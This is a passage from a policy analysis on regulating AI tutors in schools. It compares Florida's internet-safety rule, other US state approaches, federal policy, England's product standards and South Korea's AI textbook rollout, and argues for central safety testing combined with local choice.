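| Who judges what is acceptable | The district, with no federal criteria | The district, within state limits |
| Does it cover text? | The filter requirement covers only images | Yes |
| Parents' role | One public meeting | Consent for each tool, and access to records |
| What the district reports | A yearly statement of compliance | Which tools students use, and how much |
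| Required test of the product | None | None |
| Required report of failures | None | None |
| Penalty | Loss or repayment of the subsidy | None in the AI clauses |

Florida's main improvement is that outsiders can check some of what districts report. Parents can compare the public list with what appears on their child's laptop, and researchers can compare different districts' lists. The 30 days of records would also let parents read recent conversations, but in a case that unfolded over months, like the one alleged in Charlotte, most of the early conversations could be gone.

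Florida will learn how long students spend with each tool but not how often the tool fails. At the rates assumed earlier for pooled reports, the state's roughly 2.8 million public school students would produce about 80 usable incident reports a year, enough to reveal some patterns. Districts already have to send the state a report on each tool, so adding known failures would take little extra work.

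The state could enforce the rule because its board has general powers to withhold money from districts that break state rules. The board used those powers in 2021 against Alachua and Broward counties over mask mandates. But that dispute was politically prominent, and the board is unlikely to respond the same way to an incomplete list of AI tools.

By July 2028, at least 60 of Florida's 67 county districts will probably have a policy and a public list of tools, while fewer than ten will be able to show results from their own tests of how a listed tool answers children. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) noted that questions remained about how districts would apply the rule, so the state may still issue instructions that require such tests.

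### Three approaches in other states

As of August 2026, 35 states had official guidance or policies on AI in classrooms, but only some required districts to adopt a policy, according to Mills Rodrigo. Most state documents resembled what districts were writing anyway. States that go beyond guidance can require a local policy, review products or regulate vendors.

The least demanding state rules require districts to adopt an AI policy. Ohio's 2025 budget law gave every district until 1 July 2026 to do so, and a district can comply by adopting the state's model. A draft rule from the State of Utah (2026) would also give parents a list of the digital tools in their child's classroom and, on request, access to the child's school device and account. The Florida Senate's *SB 1194* (2026) would have had the state review districts' compliance with AI policies. It apparently did not become law, since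 the section it would have created is not among the legal authorities cited in the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026).

Most product review is still at the proposal or pilot stage. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model law for states, would have the state education department publish a list of the tools it has reviewed. Vendors would have to assess their products for accuracy and bias before schools use them, update the assessments each year, and report serious safety or privacy incidents to the state and the affected district within 72 hours. Florida's rule does not require such incident reports. Districts would have to do little beyond telling families which tools they use.

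The model law has large gaps, though. The state's review would have to cover privacy, alignment with teaching standards and accessibility, but not how an AI tutor answers a child in distress. The section on whether products help students learn is "intentionally left blank". The law would also exclude software that isn't designed for teaching, which probably includes general chatbots, the tools most teenagers use for schoolwork.

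California has regulated some vendors directly. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a maths tutor may fall outside it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots.

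| Measure | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's 2025 budget law | Local policy | In force; policies were due in July 2026 |
| Utah's draft rule | Local policy | Draft of June 2026 |
| Florida SB 1194 | Local policy with state review | Apparently not enacted |
| ExcelinEd's model law | State review, plus duties for vendors | A model, not a law |
| California SB 243 | Duties for vendors | In force since January 2026 |
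| California AB 1064 | Duties for vendors | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Florida SB 482 | Duties for vendors and schools | Failed in 2026 |

Vendor laws have an advantage over district rules because they apply to a product wherever a child uses it, including on a phone at home.

### What Washington asks for

The federal government has mostly encouraged schools to use AI. President Trump's April 2025 executive order on AI education supports teacher training and created a task force, as Mills Rodrigo describes. In July 2025 the Department of Education told districts they could spend federal grants on AI teaching materials, tutoring and career advice if they followed each grant's existing rules. It advised that the use of AI be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent and protective of data, but it set no test for products. It also proposed favoring some grant applicants if their projects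 expanded the use of AI.

Federal school-improvement money already carries a stricter condition. Districts that use it for their weakest schools have to choose interventions with at least "promising" evidence, the third-strongest of the four federal levels. An AI tutor backed only by a logic model would not qualify, but a district can pay for the same tutor from another budget.

The Education Department could not easily start certifying AI tutors, because the 1979 law that created it bars it from controlling schools' choice of textbooks and other teaching materials unless Congress authorizes it to. States have more freedom to act. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but he said the national law he wanted should not override state rules on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI. The Federation of American Scientists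 argues that states could use their existing purchasing powers to set common standards for AI contracts and give districts technical help.

### England's product standards

England's standards are much more detailed. The first version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), described outcomes and left the methods to vendors. The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), covers how an AI tutor should teach, respond to distress and avoid emotional dependence.

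Many of its standards address failures that American testers and families have reported. A tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a real attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode that gives answers should take some extra effort or a teacher's approval, whereas students can leave ChatGPT's Study mode without either. Filters should keep working throughout a conversation, and vendors should test each new model before release. Before switching the product on, the vendor should also confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. This could prevent misdirected alerts like those alleged in Charlotte.

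Under the standards, products should watch for signs of distress, including negative emotional language, mentions of anxiety and more use at night, and refer worrying patterns to the safeguarding lead. These signs are so common that a school could expect many false alarms. The vendor would also have to analyse much of what children write about themselves.

The standards have no legal force of their own, though some overlap with existing law. They set no pass marks, and vendors do the testing. Teachmate (2026), a company that sells AI tools for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Oak National Academy, a public body that makes lesson materials, assessed its own tools in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* (Urquhart). Both may be right, but schools have no independent confirmation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*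 (2026), Tim Davies welcomed the new sections but suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that checks based on documents don't show whether a product is safe in real use.

Until recently the UK government resisted going further. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, complained in *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that ministers had offered only to consider consulting on certification. On 10 November 2026 ministers published a plan for the education department to run a certification scheme itself, which it might make compulsory if too few vendors took part (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The scheme would cover AI tutoring tools, among other products (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

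If the Department for Education certified AI tools, it would have a conflict of interest, because it also plans to roll out AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors worry the tools will lack oversight. If the department found a serious fault in one of the AI tutors, it would embarrass its minister. An independent agency would be better placed to publish the result.

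National standards haven't resolved schools' difficulties with AI either. Eight months after the current version appeared, MPs heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026).

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea centralized much more than testing. In 2023 its education ministry announced that schools would start using AI textbooks in 2025, beginning with maths, English and computing. Most were closer to practice software than to a chatbot, with exercises that adjusted to each student and a dashboard for the teacher. Reviewers approved only 76 of 146 submissions in November 2024, but they worked fast. A lawmaker quoted by the news site Rest of World estimated that they had three months, compared with nine for printed textbooks.

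South Korea's education ministry had planned for all schools to use the AI textbooks. Parents and teachers objected to the speed, the cost and the extra screen time, and the National Assembly voted in December 2024 to strip the products of their status as official textbooks. The acting president vetoed that law, but the ministry made the first year voluntary. About a third of schools signed up, with rates ranging from 98% in Daegu to 8% in Sejong. Teachers and students then complained of errors, technical faults and extra work. In August 2025, after a change of government, the assembly passed a similar law that made the textbooks optional supplementary material. About half of the participating schools had stopped using them by that autumn. The government had spent roughly 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the textbooks.

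It is unclear how much the products themselves were to blame for this. The programme might have survived if it had been introduced more slowly or if the government had not changed. The case is stronger evidence against requiring every school to adopt a new technology on the same date than against having experts review it. If the ministry had run the same review but let schools choose from the beginning, it would have learned how few wanted the textbooks before spending so much.

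### The case for local control

Communities disagree about AI, and districts can adapt their policies to local views. Mills Rodrigo reports that Katy, Texas, banned generative AI tools through sixth grade and Haddonfield, New Jersey, through second grade, while Houston gives students an education version of ChatGPT. In Chicago, half of the school board candidates promised a parents' group that they would seek a three-year moratorium. A parent who dislikes a district's policy can vote against a board member, but it is much harder to vote against a state official who maintains a list of products.

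Districts' different choices can also work as experiments. Duval County's contract produced a useful finding about second-graders, which nobody would have learned if the state had banned AI tutoring in elementary schools. Local control also limits the damage from a mistake to one district, while South Korea's mistake affected the whole country.

These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. Districts can learn from another district's experiment only if somebody measures and publishes the result, and few districts do. Their choices are also not fully independent. One company, AI for Education, has helped write guidelines for more than 40 districts, including Chicago, Houston and Charleston County, South Carolina. Many AI tutors run on models from the same few developers, so one faulty update could affect many districts even if each chose its own tutor.

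### The case for central review

A state or national body can hire child psychologists and security engineers that a district of 1,000 students will never employ, and it can run an expensive test once instead of having each district repeat it. It also has more influence over vendors. Florida's schools teach more than twice as many students as New York City's and Los Angeles's combined, so a company that refused the state's terms would lose a large market.

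The evidence partly supports state and national oversight. After the breach at Illuminate Education, the FTC and state attorneys general won penalties and security requirements that no single district could have obtained. England's standards are far more specific than anything most districts have written. But no published study shows that children in a centrally reviewed system get safer answers from AI, and England's scheme is too new for such a study. Central reviewers can also make the same mistake as CIPA's auditors, who checked documents instead of products.

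A simple example shows what is at stake. Assume that a central body would wrongly approve an unsafe tutor 10% of the time and wrongly reject a good one 10% of the time. Districts, with less expertise, would approve the unsafe one 40% of the time and reject the good one 20% of the time. If all errors are independent, the results for 1,000 districts are:

| Who decides | Districts expected to approve an unsafe tutor | Chance that most districts approve it | Chance that a district loses a good tutor |
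|---|---|---|---|
| Central body alone | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Each district alone | 400 | Almost zero | 20% |
| Central body, then each district | 40 | Almost zero | 28% |

Central review protects more children on average but carries a one-in-ten risk of a nationwide mistake. Two reviews in a row catch the most unsafe tutors but also reject the most good ones. The 40 in the last row is optimistic, because a fault that specialists missed would probably be hard for a district to find too. The true number would lie between 40 and 100, and in the worst case the risk of a nationwide mistake would return. If central reviewers were no better than districts, most of the advantage of central review would disappear, so a state should test its reviewers by secretly including a few products with known faults.

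### Central tests, local decisions

American states and school districts already share decisions about textbooks. In about 20 states, state officials review textbooks and districts choose among them. Texas pays districts up to $40 per student for materials the state has approved but lets them buy others. A state could do the same for AI tutors by paying part of the price of any tutor that has been through its safety test.

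The central body would run the shared safety tests. After a short local check, each district would decide whether to use a tutor, for which grades, and under what supervision. Vendors would report model changes and serious failures to the central body, which could retest the product and warn every district at once.

Textbook review also shows that the main danger of state or national review is political conflict. State boards have fought for decades over how to teach evolution and slavery, and a body that judges whether an AI tutor is "viewpoint neutral" would invite the same fights. It would face fewer of them if it judged only safety and teaching quality, and published scores instead of a single verdict. A cautious district could then require a higher score than its neighbour.

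Large districts could make more use of the new freedom than small ones. A large district could study the scores, run a trial and disagree with the state. The administrator of a one-administrator district would most likely approve whatever was at the top of the list, so the state would in effect make the decision. That would still be better than approving a tutor nobody had tested.
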